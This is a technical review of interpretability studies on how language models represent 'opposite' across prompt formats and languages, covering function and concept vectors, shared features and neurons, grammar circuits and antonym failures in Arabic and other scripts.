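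*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, with a cosine similarity close to zero. The study tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) on seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered all seven relations.

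Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors from multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the model answered with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers alone don't explain the difference. They describe a function vector as closer to "antonym in multiple-choice format" than to "antonym".

Head outputs from multiple-choice prompts can trigger the antonym operation in open-ended prompts, even though they are nearly orthogonal to those from open-ended prompts. When the researchers inserted the multiple-choice outputs into shuffled open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. The reverse transfer raised it by only 0.02.

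Changing the wording matters much less. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared eight ways of asking for an antonym, including "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf's vectors are simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. Each is the average residual stream on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moving an antonym vector from one wording to another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points.

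However, all of Nadaf's wordings name the task, so the model already had information about the operation when the vector was added. Nadaf also reported the best result over all layers and many strengths of the vector. The experiment shows that the vector still works when the prompt is reworded, but not that it can supply "opposite" by itself in any wording. In the same study, vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy still gave incoherent lists of tokens when passed through the output layer. The suggestive words in GPT-J's antonym vector are apparently not typical.

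### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that do represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they compared its outputs on all pairs of their 1,050 prompts. They then calculated

$$\text{score} = \rho(S, D)$$

where *S* contains the cosine similarity of the head's outputs for each pair of prompts, and *D* is 1 if the two prompts demonstrate the same relation and 0 otherwise. The symbol *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores highly if its output for an English antonym prompt resembles its output for a French or multiple-choice antonym prompt more than its output for, say, a synonym prompt. This method is called representational similarity analysis. The sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads is the concept vector.

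Concept vectors came from different heads. In all four models, the two kinds of vector shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20. The two sets of heads lie in similar layers.

To compare the vectors, the researchers used ambiguous prompts that gave three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French translations, then a new English word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added antonym vectors from different formats.

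| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux", so the function vector from French prompts contained both the operation and an output language. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduced the bracket before an answer letter. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

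This fits an experiment in which researchers mixed Spanish antonym pairs with Spanish-to-English translations, then added a concept vector from English antonym prompts. The model moved towards the Spanish antonym rather than the English one. The vector evidently strengthened "opposite", while the prompt determined the output language. This is much closer to the separation between operation and output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where swapping in synonym features changed the answer in three languages.

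Concept vectors, however, usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one. When the researchers patched heads between formats, the most influential heads regularly included function vector heads but never concept vector heads.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept heads may detect the relation and the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads may be a backup that the model normally doesn't need. Their experiments don't distinguish between these. They also selected heads that separate all seven relations, so they may have missed a head that represents only antonyms. The steering results depend on strong interventions. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, and tuned this factor on antonym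 prompts.

### Instructions and examples

The prompt `The opposite of "small" is "` names the operation in words and contains no example pairs, so a function vector extracted from examples may not correspond to anything the model uses to complete it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues adapted the procedure to written instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They replaced the shuffled examples with texts that don't describe the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks.

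The instruction vectors from the adapted method raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, with no instruction or examples in the prompt. But the top heads for instruction prompts were mostly different from those for example prompts. The two sets of top 20 heads had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method didn't find. Their results are averages over about 50 tasks, so the overlap for antonyms alone could be higher or lower.

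In a later study, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did find attention heads shared between prompts that give examples and prompts that give instructions. They passed each head's output through the output layer and looked for heads that produced words describing the task, which they call lexical task heads. On the prompt "The antonym of push is", two of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave tokens such as "opposite" and "reverse", along with Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese words with similar meanings. On average over 17 tasks, examples and instructions shared 73% of the lexical task heads.

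The criterion is generous, because a head qualifies if one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of suitable words in as few as 10% of the prompts. The causal tests are more convincing. The researchers took these heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt and inserted them into prompts with no description of the task. Average outputs from both kinds of prompt raised accuracy to a similar extent, while outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance.

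Lexical task heads may also explain why a prompt's phrasing affects accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Across tasks, these heads were less active on prompts that the model got wrong, and amplifying them corrected some of the errors. A model can therefore represent "opposite" and still fail because the prompt's wording activates that representation too weakly.

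Whether researchers find a single vector for "opposite" depends partly on how they select attention heads. Selecting heads for their effect on shuffled examples gives a vector tied to one format, while selecting for consistency across formats, or for words that describe the task, gives a more general one.

### Moving function vectors between languages

The French antonym vector carried an unwanted bias toward French. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts increased the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so the bias may be toward foreign languages in general. In the smaller models, the effect was negligible.

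Research on translation, a different task, has found similar results. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made function vectors from English words paired with French, German or Spanish translations. They tested each vector on 120 English words in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. A vector from a single language pair raised the rank of the correct translation in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The language pairs shared six to eight of their top ten attention heads.

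In translation, the output language is part of the task. A vector that promotes Spanish, Chinese and Russian words at once seems to represent "translate" without a definite target. This is evidence that an operation can be partly separate from the language of the examples that demonstrated it. But the study measured ranks, and a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from being the model's answer.

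Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, tested another task, labelling the emotions in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian sentences. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that mixed misleading labels, such as colours, with the emotions. On Chinese sentences, the model scored 0 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. It scored 42.2 with a vector from Chinese examples and 42.7 with one from Russian examples. On English sentences, a Spanish vector did slightly better than an English one (50.2 against 48.6).

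The vectors from the five languages were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that the languages share a representation of the task. But the prompts shared a format, and Opiełka and colleagues found that a common format can make vectors similar even when the relations differ. The transfer of accuracy across languages is better evidence than the cosine similarities, though it has limits. When the prompt already contained German examples, adding the German vector slightly lowered the score on English sentences, from 61.6 to 60.2.

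## Measuring how much of the computation languages share

A function vector that works in several languages is evidence that a model shares some of its computation between them, but it doesn't measure how much. The estimate depends on what a researcher counts as shared. On the antonym prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, 20 of 27 multilingual features were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

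### Activity, influence and interventions

The simplest way to measure sharing is to count the features that are active in both languages, such as a feature for smallness that is active on both "small" and "petit". This requires no tracing, but it overstates sharing if the feature helps to produce "big" in English but does not help to produce the French answer. It can also understate sharing if the dictionary splits smallness into separate English and French features.

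A stricter count includes the feature only if it influences both answers. This excludes by-products, but the total then depends on how much influence a feature must have to be counted. It also depends on the tracing method, since methods that freeze attention patterns miss some of a feature's influence.

Researchers can also test whether a representation from one language works in another. Anthropic's researchers did this by putting temperature features from an English prompt into French and Chinese prompts. The answer changed as predicted, so the computation in those languages must be able to use the English features. This is better evidence than a count, but it doesn't give the percentage of computation that is shared, and much of the remaining computation could still be specific to each language. A failed swap is harder to interpret because the intervention may have been too weak or left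 out part of the representation.

### Overlap on translated paragraphs

The usual way to turn shared activity into a number is intersection over union. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features active on a text and on its translation, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose that 300 features are active on an English text, 260 on the Chinese translation, and 140 on both. The union contains 300 + 260 − 140 = 420 features, so the overlap is 140/420, or 0.33. The same 140 features make up 47% of the English features and 54% of the Chinese ones, which makes the sharing sound greater. A difference in size also limits the overlap. Even if all 260 Chinese features were active on the English text, the overlap would be only 260/300, or 0.87.

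An overlap of 0.33 means little without a baseline, because some features respond to things found in almost any text, such as the end of a sentence. If an English text and an unrelated Chinese text shared 60 features, again with totals of 300 and 260, their overlap would be 60/500, or 0.12. Only the difference between 0.33 and 0.12 would be due to the shared content.

Anthropic's researchers ran this comparison on paragraphs about many different topics that Claude had translated into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. They calculated the overlap for each pair of languages at each layer and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

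Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while languages shared many more features in the middle layers. One would expect this if the early layers assemble meanings from the tokens of a particular language and the late layers convert meanings back into tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

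The pattern for languages with different alphabets is informative because shared spelling can't explain it. But two models are weak evidence for a trend with size, since they may also differ in their training data. Each model also needs its own feature dictionary, and the measured overlap depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varies the mixture of training languages directly.

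Counting the features active anywhere in a paragraph avoids the problem of word order differing between Chinese and English, but it doesn't show what the features do. A paragraph about volcanoes and its translation will both activate volcano features, and the baseline of unrelated paragraphs won't remove this overlap. The test therefore measures how far the languages share concepts, and is weaker evidence that they share procedures such as finding an opposite.

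### Antonyms in nine languages

Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of learned features. They asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, which makes 54 prompts. (A table in their appendix gives the original model as Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it was Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

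For each prompt *x*, they calculated how much each neuron *v* contributed to the output:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation, *m* is the sum of the five highest logits, and the derivative, calculated with the attention patterns frozen, measures how strongly *m* responds to the neuron. A neuron entered the circuit for a prompt if its contribution was at least 0.5% of *m*.

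Arora and colleagues then looked for neurons whose contributions depended on one of three properties: the language of the prompt, the word in question, or the attribute to which the word belongs (size, speed or temperature). For each property they calculated the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite its name, it has a simple meaning here:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(v) = P\left[\mathrm{Attr}_v(x^+) > \mathrm{Attr}_v(x^-)\right]$$

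A neuron's AUROC for a property is the probability that the neuron contributes more to a randomly chosen prompt with the property, $x^+$, than to one without it, $x^-$. Ties usually count as half. There are nine prompts about "hot" and 45 about other words, which gives 405 pairs. If a neuron contributes more to the "hot" prompt in 365 of these pairs, its AUROC is 0.90. A neuron unrelated to "hot" should score about 0.5. A score of 0 is as informative as a score of 1, because it means the neuron always contributes less when the word is "hot".

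Using cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, they found hundreds of neurons for language and tens for words and attributes. These are some of the clearest:

| Property | Layer | What the automatic description mentions | Average contribution with and without the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 31 | Hindi words, including conjunctions | 24.13% and 0.00% |
| Arabic | 31 | Arabic grammatical forms | 9.42% and 0.01% |
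| "Hot" | 16 | The word "hot" and its variants | 1.66% and 0.00% |
| Size | 14 | Words such as "largest" and "size" | 1.05% and 0.00% |
| Temperature | 14 | The unit °C | 1.04% and 0.00% |

All five neurons have an AUROC of 1.000, so the "hot" neuron, for example, contributed more to each of the nine "hot" prompts than to any of the other 45, across languages written in five scripts. This is sharing in the stricter sense, because the score measures influence on the output and not just activity. Another neuron, in layer 2, scored highly for "cold", and its description includes both German "kalter" and Spanish "fria".

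The language neurons are spread over the whole model but concentrated in the last layers, which fits the paragraph test. No single language neuron controls the output language. Attribute neurons are in the middle layers. Arora and colleagues place the word neurons in the early and middle layers, but more than half of the word neurons in their list that pass the cut-off are in layer 20 or later (the model's layers run from 0 to 31).

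The likely reason is that the operand also determines the answer. Every prompt about "big" should end in "small", so a neuron that promotes words for "small" separates the "big" prompts from the rest just as well as a neuron that recognises "big". One of the top neurons for "big" is in layer 27, and its description mentions phrases for small things, so it presumably promotes the answer. Prompts asking for synonyms would distinguish the two kinds of neuron, because the answer for "big" would then be "large".

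Attribute neurons can also pass as word neurons. A neuron that responds equally to "big" and "small" but to nothing else will beat all 36 prompts about speed and temperature, and about half of the nine about "small". Its expected AUROC for "big" is therefore

$$\frac{36 + 4.5}{45} = 0.9$$

which is exactly the cut-off. The size neuron in the table scored 0.968 for "big" and 0.832 for "small", an average of 0.9, so it counts as a neuron for "big" as well as for size.

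We can't tell from these results what proportion of the word neurons is shared, because the AUROC for a word covers all nine languages at once. A neuron that contributes only to "hot" prompts, but in just five languages, has an AUROC of 5/9 plus half of 4/9, or 0.78, which is below the threshold of 0.9. To pass, it would have to work in at least eight of the nine languages. A neuron for the English word "hot" alone would never appear in the list, however important it was in English. The screening therefore shows that multilingual word neurons exist, but it excludes most of the language-specific ones.

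### Chance finds among many neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has almost 460,000 neurons, so even a rare coincidence may occur many times. The risk is highest for the language labels because each language has only six prompts. A neuron whose contributions were randomly ordered, without ties, would score at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 for a given language about once in 2,000 tests. Screening 10,000 such neurons for nine languages takes 90,000 tests, so about 44 would reach those scores by chance.

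A perfect score is much less likely to be luck. There are 25,827,165 ways to choose six of the 54 prompts, and only one gives the six Hindi prompts. Most of the languages' lists contain many perfect scores, so chance can't explain the overall result, though it may account for some of the weaker entries.

A more serious problem is that the six prompts in each language differ by only one word, so any neuron that responds to part of the shared wording will separate that language perfectly. The English list includes a neuron in layer 0 whose description mentions the word "Answer", which the researchers used to begin the model's reply. Its AUROC is 1.000, but it may have no role in English text without that word. Testing several wordings in each language would show which neurons track the language itself.

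Arora and colleagues checked for false positives in another task, the addition of two numbers below 100. They looked for neurons that track a sum's remainder after division by 3 or 7, which, unlike its last digit, is not useful for addition in base 10. They found none, as the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. But they used 10,000 addition problems, and high scores are much less likely to arise by chance with that many problems than with 54 prompts.

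One remedy is to shuffle the labels and count how many neurons still pass. Another is to adjust the cut-off for the number of tests. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this when testing thousands of automatic descriptions of signals between model components. They controlled the false discovery rate at 5%, so on average no more than about one in 20 accepted descriptions should be a chance find. They accepted 63% of the descriptions in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma-2 (2B).

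### Why there was no "antonym" neuron

Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that represented "antonym" across the 54 prompts, but they had found a comparable neuron in a task about state capitals. That neuron is in layer 23 and was important on all 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing its activation alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases.

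All 54 prompts asked for an antonym, so the researchers could not use the AUROC for this search, which compares prompts with a property to prompts without it. They could only look for a neuron that contributed to every prompt, and such a neuron might equally represent questions about words or one-word answers.

One possible reason for the absence is that "opposite" is spread over many neurons, each with a small effect. The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were also a group, and each learned feature can combine the activity of many neurons. Another possible reason is that the model uses different neurons for different attributes. One neuron in layer 19, described as responding to "duality or contrast", affected the output on speed and temperature prompts but had an average contribution of 0.00% on size prompts. It sounds like part of the antonym operation, but it isn't used for every attribute.

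The frozen attention patterns are another possible reason. In the French prompt, the "opposite" features helped direct attention heads to the right word. If a neuron in Llama affects the answer only by directing attention, its calculated contribution is zero, however much the answer depends on it. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku were also computed with frozen attention and still contained antonym features.

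The result is therefore evidence against one dominant neuron with a large direct effect on the answer, but not against a general antonym operation. Adding synonym prompts in all nine languages would allow a proper search for neurons that respond to the operation. Arora and colleagues report no steering experiments for antonyms, so no intervention has yet confirmed the estimated contributions of the word and attribute neurons.

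Neurons are still a reasonable unit for this kind of study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If operations work like facts, the "opposite" operation could be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that neurons can be described concisely.

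Automatic descriptions of neurons can leave out what the neurons do to the output. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its description doesn't mention "John" because it covers only what activates the neuron. Arora and colleagues used descriptions from the same source, so they could have overlooked a neuron that promotes opposites if its description covered only its inputs.

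### Comparison with grammar

All nine languages have ordinary words for "big" and "small", so the antonym task is much the same in each. Grammar varies more, so it is useful for testing when a model stops sharing computation between languages.

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese on two tasks. One was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is almost identical in Chinese. They measured how often each attention head in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, made a large contribution on 50 prompts in each language. The correlation was 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English.

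The second figure serves the same purpose as the unrelated paragraphs in Anthropic's test. Some heads are important in almost any task, so two tasks could have a correlation of 0.48 without being similar. The important result is that the same task in two languages had more in common than two different tasks in the same language.

Zhang and colleagues also examined two models of identical design, one trained on English and the other on Chinese. Both had developed similar circuits, with some heads that detect the repeated name and others that copy the remaining one. The two models share no components, so a similar procedure in two languages is not by itself evidence of shared components. The three graphs for the antonym prompts have the same outline, which would be weak evidence of sharing if they did not also contain the same features.

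The same head may work differently in two languages. Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification in four languages and recorded the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular word. The languages used common components, but the signals were often specific to one language, and the circuits differed in ways consistent with how closely the languages are related. A count of shared heads would not detect these differences, so the correlation of 0.72 may overstate how similar the English and Chinese computations are.

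Zhang and colleagues' other task was the past tense, which English marks on the verb ("walked") and Chinese does not. They gave Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", along with Chinese equivalents. Some attention heads in late layers promoted the right verb in both languages, along with related words such as its synonyms and antonyms. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English.

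Disabling the MLPs in the last few layers produced the sharpest contrast between English and Chinese. In English, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the correct form over the present tense fell from 97% to 47%. The share on which the correct verb was the top answer fell from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese. The model therefore seems to add a step for English to a partly shared circuit. However, it was already wrong on about three quarters of the Chinese prompts, so its accuracy there had less room to fall.

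With only two languages, it is hard to tell whether such a difference comes from the grammar or from something else about Chinese. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five model families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject, as in Spanish. In four, including Chinese, it doesn't change in the cases they tested. English is in between, because it adds an ending only in the third-person singular ("she walks").

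They gave a model two prompts that differed in the pronoun, then copied the output of one head from the first prompt into the run on the second. To measure the effect, they used the logit difference Δ between the two verb forms:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, and copying the head raises the second to −0.5. The head has restored 1.5 points of the 6-point gap, or 25%. The researchers repeated this for every head to map which heads matter in each language, then correlated the maps between languages.

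The maps were similar among languages with verb endings, even those that aren't closely related. This measure doesn't work for Chinese, whose verbs don't have two forms to compare, so Gidi and colleagues also measured how much each head raised the logit of the correct verb alone. By the second measure, languages with endings were less similar to one another, but still much more similar than they were to languages without endings. The amount of sharing thus depended on whether the researchers measured the choice of ending or the prediction of the whole form.

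The best evidence that grammar is responsible comes from English, which was more similar to the languages with verb endings when the prompt called for a third-person singular form than when it didn't. A general difference between English and the other languages can't explain this change, because both kinds of prompt were in English.

Their method has some limits. The main comparison doesn't account for whether an attention head helps or hinders the correct form, so a head with opposite effects in two languages counts as similar in both. It covers only attention heads, although the MLPs made the largest difference in the English past tense. The researchers also excluded prompts that the models answered incorrectly, and used an artificial format ("Conjugation of the verb...") instead of ordinary sentences.

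If antonyms follow the same pattern, the amount of sharing should depend on how languages form the opposite. The opposite of "small" is usually a separate word, but English forms the opposite of "possible" by adding a prefix. A model may share more of the computation for "possible" between English and French, which both use "impossible", than between English and a language whose word for "impossible" is unrelated. The Llama study can't test this because none of its six words has an English opposite formed by adding a prefix.

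## Finding why the task fails in some languages and scripts

A model can give the opposite of "small" correctly in English and get the same request wrong in another language. The wrong answer alone rarely shows why. It helps to check the steps of the computation in order, because a failure at one step usually spoils the later ones too. For `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, the checks might be:

| Question | Typical failure | Possible test |
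|---|---|---|
| Did the model assemble the word from its tokens? | An answer that fits only a fragment of the word | Try words that are single tokens |
| Did it reach the word's meaning? | The opposite of some other word or sense | Copy in the size features from an English prompt |
| Did it form the opposite? | "petit" again, or another word for "small" | Strengthen the "opposite" features |
| Did it produce the right language? | "big" | Look for "grand" among the next most probable tokens |

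If copying the size features from English corrects the French answer, the later steps evidently work, and the fault is in assembling or understanding "petit". If the answer stays wrong, the fault is probably in a later step, although the intervention may also have been too weak.

Researchers have mostly applied this kind of diagnosis to facts. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in six languages, and the model completed 21.3% of the prompts correctly. The paper sorted the errors using the logit lens, which passes the residual stream at each layer through the model's output layer. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it to the language of the prompt. In the rest, the right English answer never appeared, so by this measure almost four in five failures happened before the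 model had to choose an output language. The true share may be lower, because the method would miss an answer that the model represented without any English word.

Answers in the wrong script are easy to notice but seem to be a minority of errors. In *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026), which examined questions about text in images, only 9–15% of failed Thai answers and under 3% of failed Hindi answers were mainly in the wrong script. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) asked models for kinship terms and classified 2,758 wrong answers. About 58% contained a different kinship term from the right language, while 17% contained no character of the requested script. In the French antonym prompt, the equivalent of the more common error would be "petit" (a French word, but not the antonym) rather than "big" (the right meaning, but in English).

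### Models trained on different amounts of English

The most detailed study of antonym failures is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Abir Harrasse, Florent Draye and colleagues. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main models follow the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. Each model was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, so the model with 20% English had roughly 710 million tokens of Arabic, while the one with 90% English had only 89 million.

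Harrasse and colleagues also trained four smaller models, with four layers each, on translated children's stories. They trained another 12-layer model on equal parts German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. They included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison. All their own models used the same tokeniser, which they trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

To measure how far a transcoder feature *f* is tied to one language, they counted the text sequences in each language *l* on which it was active, $A_l(f)$. They turned these counts into proportions and calculated the entropy:

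$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

Dividing by the maximum, log 5, puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1. A feature split evenly between English and French scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and fell towards the output. This matches the pattern Anthropic found with translated paragraphs. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so shared features in the middle layers do not require English in the training data. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar curve apart from a jump in the last layer, which the researchers attribute to weakly active features. The four-layer models had about the same entropy in every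 layer, perhaps because they have too few layers for separate stages.

A feature can have fairly high entropy without having a shared meaning, for example if it responds to one Arabic word and an unrelated German one. Harrasse and colleagues suspect that this happens in the earliest layers, where about 25,000 features per layer have to cover the tokens of five languages. For their main results, they therefore used only the 100 sequences on which each feature was most active. They also traced individual prompts, because entropy measures when a feature is active, not whether it affects the answer.

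### When the model copies "men"

One of these prompts was `The opposite of "men" is "`, with its translations. The attribution graphs contained two competing groups of features. One represents men and women and favours "women", while the other copies "men" from the prompt. The outcome depended on the language and the training mixture:

| English in training data | Results |
|---|---|
| 90% | Languages that failed lacked the men-and-women group. Arabic also lacked most other multilingual groups. |
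| 70% | The group was still missing wherever the model failed. Only English activated it strongly enough. |
| 50% | The group appeared in more languages, including Arabic. |
| 20% | More languages had the group and answers improved, especially in Latin script. Arabic and Chinese still had weaker groups. |

Arabic gained the group between the 90% and 50% models, probably because its share of the training data rose from 2.5% to 12.5%, although the share of English also fell. Script and tokeniser can't explain the change, because they were the same in every mixture. The amount of training text is only part of the explanation, since Arabic and Chinese were still behind in the 20% model, where all five languages had equal shares.

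General skill in a language was a poor predictor of success on this prompt. Even the 90% model predicted ordinary text in the four minority languages fairly well. But the graphs cover only one pair of words, and the study does not report accuracy across many antonyms.

A group that is missing from a pruned graph may be present in the model but weak. Harrasse and colleagues also measured the activation of the men-and-women group directly. It was consistently higher in English than in the other languages, and the gap narrowed as the mixture became more balanced. The languages therefore seem to differ more in how strongly they activate the group than in whether they have it at all.

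We would also expect copying if the signal for "opposite" were too weak, as it was on the French prompt after Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features.

To test whether the two groups really compete, Harrasse and colleagues proposed four checks. The most important was an intervention, and they did carry it out. For a group of *n* features with output vectors $v(f_i)$, they added

$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

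to the residual stream. They tried values of α from 1 to 30 for the men-and-women group and from −30 to −1 for the copying group. Strengthening the first while weakening the second corrected every failure they examined.

The researchers also compared the remaining mixtures and examined why German and French did better than Arabic and Chinese. One reason they give is that German and French share more features with English. The last check was meant to compare how active the two groups are, but they report activations only for the men-and-women group. We therefore don't know whether copying is stronger in the languages that fail or is just counteracted less.

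The intervention is good evidence that the model can still produce the right Arabic word, so the last step of the diagnosis works, but it is weaker evidence about why the model fails. α was chosen to get the best effect, and any vector that strongly promotes "women" might have worked. A useful control would add the same vector to a prompt that asks for a synonym of "men". If the model answered "women" there too, the vector would be promoting that word rather than the antonym operation.

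"Men" and "women" are also a different kind of opposite from "small" and "big". They are nouns that divide adults into two groups, which makes them closer to complementary opposites than to the ends of a scale. They often appear together in the phrase "men and women", so a model could learn the association without a general notion of opposites. The feature group is named for this particular pair, which is consistent with that possibility. A model that copies "men" in Arabic might still handle "small" correctly, or the reverse.

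### Why Arabic is harder even with a balanced tokeniser

Training a tokeniser on equal amounts of each language gives every language a fair share of the vocabulary. Harrasse and colleagues checked this with tokenisers for single languages and found ratios close to 1 for all five, including 1.06 for Arabic. But a fair share doesn't ensure that words split in useful places:

| Measure | Arabic | English |
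|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Agreement between token boundaries and meaningful parts of words | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens that are meaningless fragments | 89% | 58% |

The tokeniser splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", which are both meaningful. It splits the Arabic *al-radar* ("the radar") into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the first token combines the article with part of the noun. Arabic attaches the article and several other short words to the word that follows, and it often changes the inside of a word where English would add an ending (*rajul* is "man" and *rijal* is "men"). A tokeniser that merges frequent strings of letters is therefore unlikely to split Arabic words into their meaningful parts.

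The first layers then have to put the split words back together. In the 12-layer models, this continued up to layer 3, leaving fewer layers for finding the answer. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the link from their embeddings to the feature group needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. This correlation is limited evidence because the study covers only five languages and the researchers measured the link before any layer had reassembled the words, when a fragment would be expected to match poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives "contraire" in two pieces and still answers correctly, so splitting is not always harmful.

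A second task gave a similar result. The 20% model failed on "Football, cycling, baseball are all" only in Arabic, and strengthening a group of features for naming sports corrected the answer. The model could produce the right word, but the features that promote it were too weak. A direct test of tokenisation would compare Arabic words that are single tokens with equally common Arabic words that are split into several tokens. Chinese would need a separate explanation, because the figures on meaningless fragments cover only Arabic and English.

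Harrasse and colleagues then fine-tuned some models on individual languages and compared their features before and after. Fine-tuning strengthened weak features in the late layers and the links leading to them, which improved output in the target language. The early layers became better at assembling words in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese, where the researchers suggest that the model memorised more of the language instead of learning rules. Because fine-tuning changed both the early and late layers, the experiment doesn't show which had caused more of the errors.

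### Separating script from language

French and Arabic differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and the way their words split into tokens, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of script. Other comparisons change fewer things at once:

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters | Language and words | Script, tokens |
| Hindi in Devanagari and Latin letters | Language and words | Script, tokens, familiarity of the spelling |
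| Everyday words shared by Hindi and Urdu | The spoken words | Script, tokens, amount of training text |
| Arabic in two training mixtures | Language, script and tokens | Amount of training text |

None of the script studies below uses antonyms, so they can only suggest what would happen to "small" and "big".

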